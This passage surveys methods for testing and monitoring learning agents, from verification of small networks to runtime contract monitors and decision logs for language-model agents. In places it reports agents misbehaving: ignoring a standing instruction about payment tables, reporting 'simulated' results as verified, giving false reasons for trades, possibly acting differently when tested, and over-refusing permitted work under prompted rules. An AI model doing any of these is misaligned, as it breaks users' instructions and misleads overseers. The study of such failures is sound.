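The way Li and colleagues set the tolerances also limits the method. They ran thousands of tests on the original agent and widened each tolerance whenever that agent broke the relation, so the tolerances allow for any fault the original agent has. They therefore recommend these learned tolerances only for regression testing, which checks whether a later version has got worse. A developer who knows the task well can set the tolerances by hand instead.

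A relation can also be wrong for a particular agent. If the robot's hazard estimate rises from 0.795 to 0.805, its action may change from "go" to "wait". That breaks the relation for fixed lists of actions, even though the robot is doing what it should. Any policy that uses more than one action from a list has to switch between them at some input. A better relation for the robot specifies a direction by requiring that raising the hazard estimate, with everything else unchanged, never turns "wait" into "go".

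### Proving a property over a range of states

A tester could check the improved relation on a million pairs of states and still miss one that violates it. For some neural networks, a solver can check all the pairs at once.

Suppose a tiny network gives "wait" the score $2\max(0, h - 0.5)$, where $h$ is the hazard estimate, and always gives "go" the score 0.5. The robot takes the action with the higher score. If $h$ is above 0.8, the score for "wait" is $2h - 1$, which is more than 0.6, so the robot waits. This argument covers every value of $h$ above 0.8, including those a random test would never draw.

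The function $\max(0, x)$ is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which ReLUs output zero, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU. A network with 64 of them has up to $2^{64}$, or about 18 quintillion, so a practical solver has to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

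The classic example of verifying a trained network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for ReLUs and tried it on the networks of an ACAS Xu prototype. The solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes using it to verify safety properties of the prototype. The network was small by today's standards, with about 13,000 parameters according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022).

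*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) applied newer solvers to learning agents that manage computer networks. One of these agents, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each segment of a streamed video. Earlier studies checked point properties, each of which concerns a single state that a person has chosen. For example, if almost no video is buffered and the connection has a particular low speed, Pensieve must not choose the highest quality. Checking this property doesn't cover other speeds, and the tester has to know which states are worth checking.

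A range property covers every state within stated limits. One of Zangooei and colleagues' properties is that a slightly faster connection must never make Pensieve lower the quality by three or more of its six levels. To check it, they gave the solver two copies of the network. The second copy receives the same state as the first, except for a slightly higher measured speed. For each forbidden pair of choices, such as the highest level from the first copy and the lowest from the second, the solver looks for a state that produces the pair. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time after ten minutes.

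The researchers repeated the check at six stages of training. In the larger of two Pensieve networks, violations became less common during training, but a few remained at the end. The solver proved some parts of the property at one stage that were false at a later one. A proof therefore applies only to one set of weights, and an agent that keeps learning would need a new proof after every update.

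The smaller network, with 27,142 parameters, earned almost the same reward as the larger one, with 103,174, but produced about 45% fewer "unknown" results. A builder who wants a proof may therefore want to try a smaller network first. Using several solvers also helps. For the larger network, about 60% of the answered questions were answered by only one of the two solvers.

The range of inputs tested matters as much as the verdict. Zangooei and colleagues also tested Aurora, an agent that decides how fast to send data, on three properties. When they limited each of its nine inputs to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. With the full ranges, one solver found a violation of every property, and the other two ran out of time. Limiting all nine inputs to 70% leaves only $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. The proofs may still be useful if the excluded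 combinations are rare in practice, but a solver doesn't measure how often each state occurs.

Solvers can also find failures that few testers would think to look for. A third agent divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In one lightly loaded state, it gave a group 3 units of capacity. Changing the agent's inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation to 29 units.

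Passing such checks doesn't make a policy good. As Zangooei and colleagues point out, an agent that always takes the same action would pass, like the robot that always waits. People still have to decide which properties matter. The networks in the study are also tiny compared with a language model.

### How rounding can break a proof

Solvers usually work with exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them. Suppose the tiny network above gives "go" a score of 0.6 instead of 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the robot still waits whenever the hazard estimate is above 0.8, because $2h - 1$ is then above 0.6. But a computer that keeps only three decimal places stores an estimate of 0.8001 as 0.800. Both scores are then 0.600, so the robot may drive.

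Real computers keep many more digits, but the problem remains. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. The answer is 1, but a computer that works from left to right in a common number format and rounds down gets 0. It would get 1 if it did the subtraction first, so the result depends on the order of the steps. *TAO* (2025) notes that this order can vary between computers running the same network.

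In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can make a verifier's conclusion false. They found inputs that made a trained network violate properties a verifier had supposedly proved. A sound proof has to allow for the rounding on the computer that will run the policy. Requiring the winning score to lead by a margin larger than the possible error would help.

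### Rules about an agent's own predictions

All the tests so far cover only the agent's actions. Some agents also predict what will happen after each possible action, and a tester can check those predictions even when nobody knows the best action. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) tests such predictions in an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a two-player strategy game.

Each player has a base at one end of each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings, which produce marines, banelings and immortals. These soldiers march down their lane and attack automatically. Each type is strong against one of the others and weak against the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases, which start with 2,000 points of health. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the lowest-health base loses.

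The agent looks two rounds ahead before each purchase. It uses three learned components:

- A ranking of actions picks out the purchases worth considering for each side.
- A transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds after those purchases.
- A value function estimates the probability of winning from a predicted state.

The predictions form a search tree that starts from the current state and branches with every pair of purchases. The agent picks the purchase with the best outcome, assuming that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. This procedure, minimax, is a standard method with known properties, so Lam and colleagues attribute mistakes to the learned components. Testers can therefore check individual predictions without following the whole calculation.

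There are far too many predictions to read one by one. The researchers store every tree in a database, with separate tables for games, states, actions and estimated chances of winning. Each state has named fields, such as the health of a base or the number of marines in part of a lane. The tester writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and the database returns every prediction that matches. The rule that the enemy's top base cannot gain health looks like this:

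`outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0`

The input state is the state before the purchases, and the output state is the predicted result. The five-point margin excludes trivial errors. Lam and colleagues distinguish three classes of rule.

| Class | What the rule compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Static state | Fields of one predicted state | A player has immortals in a lane but no building that produces them |
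| Transition | A state and the state predicted to follow it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | A prediction and the prediction for a mirrored situation | Swapping the lanes does not swap the predicted soldiers |

Symmetry rules are metamorphic relations applied to predictions. The mirrored situations never came up in the game, so the researchers create them by swapping the lanes or the players, run the agent's networks on them, and store the results alongside the originals.

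### Impossible predictions in one game

The agent won 80–90% of its games against a range of other agents. Its developers examined one game that it lost, in which it made 29 decisions. The enemy's top base gained more than five points of health in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions, or about a quarter. These violations appeared at almost every decision after the first two. (Lam and colleagues also give 1,227 as the most transitions in any one tree. Twenty-nine trees of that size would hold only 35,583, so the two figures can't be counting the same thing, and the share is only a rough guide.)

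The same check on the agent's own top base found 2,403 violations, across five decisions. Another rule found 6,311 predictions, all from the first five decisions, in which an enemy base lost health although the agent had no buildings to produce attackers. A rule for immortals found 663 predicted states in which they appeared without a building to produce them, 611 of them from the last decision before the agent lost. The corresponding rule for banelings found only two violations.

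The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals, which it rarely bought. They also noticed that the impossible gains in health were most common when the agent's own base was weak, and suggest more training in such situations. An average win rate would not have pointed to either problem. The number of violations can far exceed the number of separate faults, because the agent uses the transition model for every branch of every tree, and a single fault in the model can produce thousands of impossible predictions.

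### Who writes the rules

The researchers then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none knew the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of the two-hour session. The researchers judged 98 to be sound, meaning that any violation is a real error. Another 12 described things that are usually true, so a violation is only a reason to look more closely. The remaining 16 were unsound because the students had misunderstood the game.

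One rule in eight would have raised false alarms. The researchers could identify the unsound rules because they knew the game well, but a team testing an agent in a less familiar setting might miss them. Retraining an agent to satisfy an unsound rule can do harm.

About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than variations on the examples the students had seen. More than half concerned cause and effect. The agent broke one student's rule that a player whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly checking the limits of a few variables, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the researchers' 15 categories. A team would probably do better with rules from several people than with a long list from one.

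The delivery robot has no search tree, but its value table also consists of predictions. A useful rule would flag any state in which the highest value is still exactly zero, since the robot may be preferring an action it has never tried. Applying this rule to the whole table would find the icy hill even if no one had thought to test for ice.

### What a broken rule shows when the play is good

If a sound rule is broken, the prediction is false. The decision may still be right, because the agent only needs to rank its options correctly. Suppose the enemy's base has 1,500 points of health and the agent prefers whichever purchase leaves it weaker. In reality, buying marines would reduce the base to 1,300, and buying banelings would leave it at 1,500. Three invented transition models make these predictions:

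| Model | Enemy health after marines | Enemy health after banelings | Breaks the health rule | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 1,600 | yes | marines (right) |
| B | 1,600 | 1,400 | yes | banelings (wrong) |
| C | 1,450 | 1,350 | no | banelings (wrong) |

Model A overestimates both purchases by 100 points, so it still ranks them correctly. Model C makes only possible predictions but chooses badly. A test based on this rule would flag model A and pass model C. Many violations may also occur in branches that did not affect the final choice.

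Lam and colleagues' counts don't show that impossible predictions caused the agent to lose the game, because the researchers report no counts from games it won, where the same errors might be just as common. A more direct test would replace the impossible predictions with possible ones, run the search again and see whether the agent buys something else.

Because of these violations, a builder can't say that the agent has learned the rules of the game, however often it wins. The win rate is also a weaker guide than it seems to how the agent would do against new opponents, since they may lead it into states where its errors change the ranking. In the lost game, the agent predicted immortals without buildings mostly at the final decision, when its position was already bad. Good results in familiar states are weak evidence of how it would cope in states like that.

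An agent's report of its reasons can be faithful even if the prediction behind it was false. Suppose model A's agent reports that it bought marines because it expected the enemy's base to be weaker than after buying banelings. The report is faithful because the agent based the purchase on those predicted values, even though one of them was impossible. To check the report, a tester has to compare it with the stored prediction.

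### Why the variables need known meanings

The rule about base health works only because the database has a field for it. The developers chose the fields when they designed the agent, and its transition model has to predict in those terms. Lam and colleagues note that AlphaGo could be tested in a similar way, since it searches through actual Go positions.

MuZero, a later game-playing program, also plans ahead, but it searches through lists of numbers whose meanings it developed during training. Nobody assigned any of those numbers to the position of a piece, so a tester could store the whole search tree and still be unable to write a rule about an illegal position. When Lam and colleagues published their study, they knew of no method that could reliably translate such lists into variables people understand. Even if one of the numbers rose and fell with base health, a tester would need to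 run an experiment that altered the number to find out whether the agent used it to represent base health.

Builders can avoid the problem by making the agent predict named quantities, but they have to choose those quantities in advance. For example, the Tug-of-War agent's states record only how many soldiers are in each quarter of a lane, so testers can't write a rule that checks the soldiers' exact positions. With an agent like MuZero, testers can still compare outputs, such as by mirroring a Go position and checking that the estimated chance of winning stays the same. If it changes, they know something is wrong, but not which prediction in the search caused it.

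## Checking invariants over long runs

Whether the delivery robot's battery ever reaches zero depends on the weather and the map as well as the program, so the builder has to watch the robot work. Even if it completes 1,000 simulated delivery rounds without running flat, it may still fail at a rate too low for that many rounds to reveal.

### What a clean record proves

Let $p$ be the chance that a round ends with a flat battery. If the rounds are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

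$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean runs, the builder can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean rounds, that limit is 0.3%. A firm with 100 robots that each make 20 rounds a day could still have six flat batteries a day.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were 0.3% or higher, a clean record of 1,000 rounds would occur at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how likely each rate was before the test.

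Showing that a failure rate is low takes a lot of testing. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean rounds, or about 340 years for one robot at an hour per round. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need 300 million miles without an accident to show that its car is worth deploying.

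No number of clean runs brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero, so this kind of test can't prove that the battery never goes flat. If it goes flat in one of 1,000 rounds, the claim is false, and the builder can only say that the failure rate is below about 0.47%.

The builder also has to count every run. At a failure rate of 0.3%, one in 20 batches of 1,000 rounds has no failures just by luck. Someone who runs 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could mislead people by reporting only that one.

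Missing runs cause a similar problem. A robot with a flat battery may be unable to upload its record, so failed rounds are the most likely to be missing. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) describe a case from their tests of language-model agents in *Beyond pass@1*. Three models they used through free accounts reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones. This inflated the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%, and the researchers switched to paid models.

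### Why steps are not separate tests

The formula requires independent samples, but the steps of a round depend on one another. The battery level at each step, for example, is the previous level minus whatever the robot has just used. If a storm lasts 40 steps, the robot's 40 decisions to wait count as only one test of how a storm affects the battery. So if each of the 1,000 rounds has 500 steps, the builder can't use the 500,000 clean steps to claim a failure rate below 3 in 500,000 per step.

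Counting steps can make worthless evidence look strong. Suppose no step uses more than two points of charge and every test starts with a full battery of 100, so the battery can't reach zero in fewer than 50 steps. A million tests of 40 steps each would give 40 million steps without an empty battery, whatever the policy. Test runs have to last as long as the runs the claim covers.

Whole runs can also depend on one another. A thousand runs with the same random seed are one run repeated. If the simulator uses weather from only ten days, repeating each day 100 times, and the weather alone decides whether the battery runs out, the builder has only ten independent samples. The bound is then about 26% instead of 0.3%.

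### When the count starts again

A clean record is evidence about one policy in one environment. If the builder tests the robot in summer, the result may not hold in winter, when cold batteries store less charge. The builder also has to restart the count after changing the program, even to fix a bug.

More training can make an agent less reliable. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of an agent during training and tested each one for 160,000 episodes. Reliability went up and down between versions, and the last version was not reliable. Their explanation is that these failures are rare during training, so training does little to prevent them.

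The builder of a robot that keeps learning could freeze each version and test it before release. Alternatively, the builder could test the learning rule by starting 1,000 copies of the robot, letting each learn for a month in its own conditions, and counting how many run out of battery. Each copy's month is one sample, however many rounds it contains. If no copy runs out, the chance that a robot will do so in its first month is below about 0.3%. The result doesn't cover the second month, when the robots may have learned something new.

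### A fall every 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind took older methods for estimating the probability of rare events and adapted them to learning agents. They trained agents to keep a simulated human body standing. Each episode began from a different standing pose, and the agent failed if the head dropped below 0.7 meters. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, the median agent of five fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes.

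The $3/n$ rule can also be used to estimate how many episodes a tester needs to see a rare failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester needs about 3 × 110,000, or 330,000, random episodes, which is more than the agent needed for training. With 10,000 episodes, the tester would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Random testing is also a poor way to choose between reliable agents. In a comparison of 50 versions, 36 had no failures in random testing, so the researchers had no basis for choosing among them.

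The obvious remedy is to test the poses most likely to cause a fall. A neural network could learn to predict these, but the finished agent falls too rarely to provide enough examples. The researchers instead trained the network on existing records of weaker versions of the same agent, which had fallen more often during training, so they didn't have to run new episodes. The network's inputs were the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program had added to the agent's actions.

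To find a fall, the search program draws 10,000 poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. Predicting falls takes far less computing than simulating the episodes. The researchers also tried the method on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as failure.

| | Humanoid | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
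| Random episodes per failure | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes per failure with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Reduction in episodes | 3,100 times | 198 times |

These are medians over five agents. The time saving was smaller because training the humanoid predictor took 70 minutes. Even so, finding a fall took a little over an hour in total, compared with 77 hours with random testing.

A simpler method is to rerun the poses that caused falls during training. For the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 episodes to find one fall. It found no falls for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but was still vulnerable to others.

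### From a search to a failure rate

The search is designed to pick hard poses, so one fall in 33 episodes is not the agent's failure rate. To estimate that rate, the tester has to use importance weighting, which corrects for how often each kind of situation came up in the test.

Suppose storms occur in 1% of the robot's rounds, and the battery runs flat in a tenth of those rounds and no others. The true failure rate is 0.1%. A random test of 1,000 rounds would include about ten storms and have a 37% chance of producing no failures. The builder instead makes half of the test rounds stormy, and 50 of the 500 stormy rounds fail. Storms are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each of these failures counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 1/50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

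In general, if $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use and $q(x)$ is how often the test chooses it, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. This requires only that the test has some chance of choosing every situation in which the agent can fail. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise choice is to make $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)$ times the square root of the chance of failure. Of two equally common poses, one that is four times as likely to cause a fall should therefore come up twice as often.

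They checked their estimates against 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, weighted testing needed 15,000 humanoid episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, weighted testing needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. These reductions, 34 times and 14 times, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

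The estimate is right on average, but a builder usually runs the test only once, and a single estimate can be far off. In the storm example, ordinary rounds are 99% of use but only half of the test, so a failure in one of them would count as 1.98 failures and triple the estimate to about 0.3%. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous situation as safe, most tests will miss it and give a rate that is too low, while a few will catch it and give a rate that is far too high.

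The method therefore relies on the finished agent failing much as its weaker versions did. If late training gave the humanoid a new way of standing with a new weakness, the earlier falls would do little to predict it. The researchers acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such a case and suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Their check against millions of random episodes shows that the assumption held well enough in these two tasks. A builder with real robots could not run that many episodes and would have to rely on the assumption without checking it this way.

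### Longer tasks for language-model agents

Khanal and colleagues measured how the reliability of language-model agents changes with task length by running ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 episodes. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

The decline depended on the kind of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for editing code fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the score for processing documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is a rough measure of an agent's workload. A 45- to 60-minute document task may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

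An agent whose steps each succeed independently with probability 0.99 would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. The researchers argue that real agents do worse than this kind of calculation predicts, because an agent tends to keep a wrong idea once it has formed one. They treat a long task as four times the length of a short one, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. But by this measure, only two of their ten models did worse than predicted on long tasks. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, succeeded on 73.7% of short tasks, which predicts 29.5% on long ones, but it achieved 62.6%.

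This doesn't show that steps are independent. Dependence can raise the success rate, because when mistakes cluster in the same runs, more runs have none. The long tasks also differed from the short ones in more than length.

Repeated attempts at the same task show more clearly how an average can mislead. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times out of eight on only 2% of tasks, but it did so on 25%. The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, so its success rate could change a lot with a different mix of tasks.

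In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a more controlled way, by adding subtasks. They collected over 3,100 runs of agents that used web pages, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot arm. Success declined slowly with the first few extra subtasks, then dropped sharply beyond a point that depended on the kind of task. The study used models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, so newer models may handle more subtasks before the drop.

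One type of failure matters especially for invariants. A user tells a database agent never to touch the payment tables, and much later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, even though the instruction is still in the text the model receives. A test that stopped before the cleanup would have recorded no failure.

Clean test runs are also weaker evidence of how a model will behave in actual use if it can distinguish tests from actual use, since it may behave differently during tests.

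### How early mistakes persist

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how strongly an agent's steps can depend on one another. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. Because of this one mistake, it spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

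To see how common this pattern is, the researchers studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run and record where the first fault behind the failure entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the first visible sign of failure was 67% of the run.

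In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

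An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, including runs where nobody had clearly flagged one. None of the responses fully removed the false belief or faulty plan. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that caused the problem. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have fixed the problem in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

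These figures come from annotations by Claude, an AI model, and the researchers did not check how well its annotations agree with people's. The closest comparison is with existing human labels, which mark the step in each of the 88 runs where a correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's starting point was within one step of that label in 59% of runs and earlier in most of the rest. The sample was not random. The study also included no successful runs, and agents may ignore contrary evidence just as often when they succeed. We therefore can't conclude from the 72% that ignoring evidence causes failure, or tell how well an alarm based on such evidence would work.

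### Contracts checked at every step

If a mistake can go unnoticed for most of a run, it makes sense to check the invariants at every step, not only the result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that does this using contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. A program translates both into state machines, which track what has happened so far.

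Suppose an agent may issue refunds only after approval and only up to $42. The state machine for this guarantee needs two working states. The table shows how each event changes the state.

| Current state | Approval | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | move to "approved" | violation | violation |
| Approved | no change | no change | violation |

The monitor looks up each tool call in a state machine before the call runs. If the call would lead to a violation, the monitor blocks it, leaves the state unchanged and reports to the agent which rule the call would have broken. The monitor can also apply the same state machine to a recorded run.

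Some rules need a check at the end of the session. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation for every refund, no single step breaks the rule, because the agent can always send the confirmation later. At the end, the monitor reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on customer-service tasks from seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedure permitted some requests and forbade others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four setups.

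| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

Prompting and the second model made the system safer mainly by making it refuse too much. The contracts made it equally safe with almost no loss of useful work. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that prompting blocked fell to 45%, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

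For rules like the refund limit, a monitor can give a stronger guarantee than a record with no violations. If every refund has to pass through the monitor, and the monitor's code is correct, no refund above $42 can go out, however the model behaves. The builder then has to verify the monitor, which is ordinary code. But the monitor can only check what it can observe. For another benchmark, the researchers wrote contracts for the 37 rules that the monitor could check from the tools' names, arguments and order of calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database.

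On that benchmark, an agent using Claude 3.7 got the right final result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. There was no task on which it also obeyed every rule in all four attempts. However, in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is much less serious than giving an unapproved refund. A count of violations is therefore of little use unless it shows which rules the agent broke.

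The monitor has to act before the robot's battery is empty, because at zero charge there is no action left to block. It could block "go" whenever the charge left after the next stretch would not cover the trip back to a charging point. In the earlier example, it would send the robot to recharge at 21 points, while the robot can still get back. This works only under the contract's assumption that a stretch never uses more than two points and no long storm interrupts the trip back. Even after verifying the contract, the builder still has to find out how often that assumption fails.

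### Compliance in Agent Behavioral Contracts

Many rules for language-model agents are less clear-cut than a refund limit. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard rules, such as never revealing personal data, from soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent may briefly break a soft rule if it recovers in time. Compliance depends on three numbers, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$, and has two conditions for a session of a given length:

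- With probability at least $p$, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least $p$, whenever the share of soft rules obeyed falls below $1-\delta$, it returns to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

For example, with $p = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, at most one session in 100 may contain a hard violation, and the agent has three steps to recover whenever it breaks more than a tenth of the soft rules. The definition doesn't limit how often the agent may need to recover, so the agent could slip into an unprofessional tone at every other step and still comply.

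Under the $3/n$ rule, a tester needs about 300 independent clean sessions to support a claim of $p = 0.99$ for the hard rules with 95% confidence. In the main experiment, Bhardwaj ran 30 sessions per model with a contract, running each of ten financial-advice tasks three times. Even if all 30 were clean and independent, they would support a $p$ of only about 0.90.

The paper also reports that agents with contracts obeyed, on average, 88% to 100% of hard rules. This average is different from the probability in the definition. Mistral Large 3 scored 88% but averaged 4.2 hard violations per session. A single hard violation makes a session noncompliant, so very few of its sessions may have complied.

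### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift, the gradual movement of an agent away from its intended behavior. The drift score $D$ runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. The proof assumes that drift follows this equation:

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant push away from the intended behavior, $\gamma$ is the strength of the contract's corrections, and the last term is random noise. The corrections grow with the drift $D$ until they balance the push at $D = \alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 per turn and $\gamma$ is 0.2, drift settles around 0.1.

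This result is standard mathematics, and it applies to an agent only if the agent's drift follows the equation. By the theorem, average drift stays below 1 if $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$, but the score can't exceed 1 anyway. A useful bound requires good estimates of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and some reason to expect them to stay the same in longer sessions.

The experiments give little support for this. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last. According to the equation, average drift should change fastest at the start and then level off. Bhardwaj counts the drift as bounded because it stayed below a preset alarm level, but it was still rising when the sessions ended.

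Another experiment removed the recovery mechanism, which prompts an agent to correct its soft violations. If this mechanism supplies the corrections in the equation, drift should have increased without it. Instead, average drift stayed the same to three decimal places for each of four models, and it was also identical in three other versions of the contract. Such matches would be very unlikely if each version had its own independent sessions, as the paper states.

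### A comparison that could have only one result

The main experiment compared agents with and without contracts on seven models. Agents with contracts received the rules in their prompts and had a monitor check every turn, while the others had neither. The paper's main finding is that agents with contracts "detect" 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the others miss. This difference follows from the design, because an agent with no rules and no monitor cannot detect a violation, however it behaves.

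A better comparison applies the same rules to both groups. Bhardwaj did this afterwards by running the same evaluator over the sessions without contracts, and found only 0 to 0.3 soft violations per session. By this measure, the agents without contracts obeyed 98% of the soft rules on average, compared with 83% for the agents with contracts.

If contracts only reveal existing violations, as the paper argues, in the way a new test suite reveals old bugs, the evaluator should have found about as many violations in the sessions without contracts. Perhaps the longer prompts or the requests for correction led agents to break more soft rules, or the evaluator judged the two groups differently despite using the same rules. Sessions had six turns, so the agents with contracts averaged about one violation per turn, as they would if a single rule failed almost every time. To check these possibilities,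 people would need to read a sample of sessions from both groups without knowing which had contracts.

The results for hard rules are more favorable. Compliance rose from 84% to 88% with Mistral Large 3 and from 91% to 95% with Claude Opus 4.6, but did not change significantly with the other five models. However, the monitor only recorded hard violations, without prompting the agents to correct them. The improvement may therefore come from having the rules in the prompt. A third group with the rules but no monitor would have tested this.

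## What decision logs record and how they are checked

When the delivery robot's battery goes flat, the builder wants to know which decision led to it and what information the robot had at the time. The registers have changed many times since then, so the builder needs a log written at each decision. The table lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct one decision.

| Field | Example from the robot | What the investigator can't do without it |
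|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor readings, hazard estimate 0.3, battery 64 | Check whether a safety rule applied |
| State carried between steps | Value table, exploration flag off | Trace the choice to earlier experience |
| Version and settings | Program version, hazard limit 0.8, random seed | Rerun the same program |
| Options considered | Go 5.0, wait 4.8, recharge 3.1 | See what the robot passed over, and how narrowly |
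| Action | Go | Know what there is to explain |
| Result | Reward, next state, battery 62 | Link the decision to its consequences |
| Stated rationale | "value" | Test the report |

In the robot, the same ordinary program produces all seven items. In an agent built on a language model, the surrounding software can supply most of them, but the model generates the rationale.

### One order by a trading agent

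Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, survey research on language-model agents that trade, and they use an invented example to show what a full record would contain. On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed. (NVDA is the stock symbol of the chipmaker Nvidia.) The agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss leads the firm to review the trades. The record of the Day 5 order looks like this:

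| Field | Contents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The headline, with its feed and arrival date; share prices up to Day 5 | Internal record, which the source feed can confirm or refute |
| Retrieved context | The stored belief, with its date and a link to the headline | Internal record |
| Model version and settings | Model, version, prompt template, sampling settings | Internal record |
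| Rationale and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside", 90% | The agent's word |
| Intent and authorization | Request for 1,000 shares, check against a 3,000-share limit, approval by the head of the desk | Internal record |
| Shares bought | 800 of the 1,000 | External record: the broker's confirmation |
| Replay | Same action in most reruns | Repeat of the decision |

The firm's software writes the internal records, so it can note the model version, the approval and the size of the order without relying on the model's account. But the rationale exists only as text that the model generated. The log can show that the agent gave this reason on Day 5, but not that the reason led to the order. In experiments, trading agents have been found to give false reasons.

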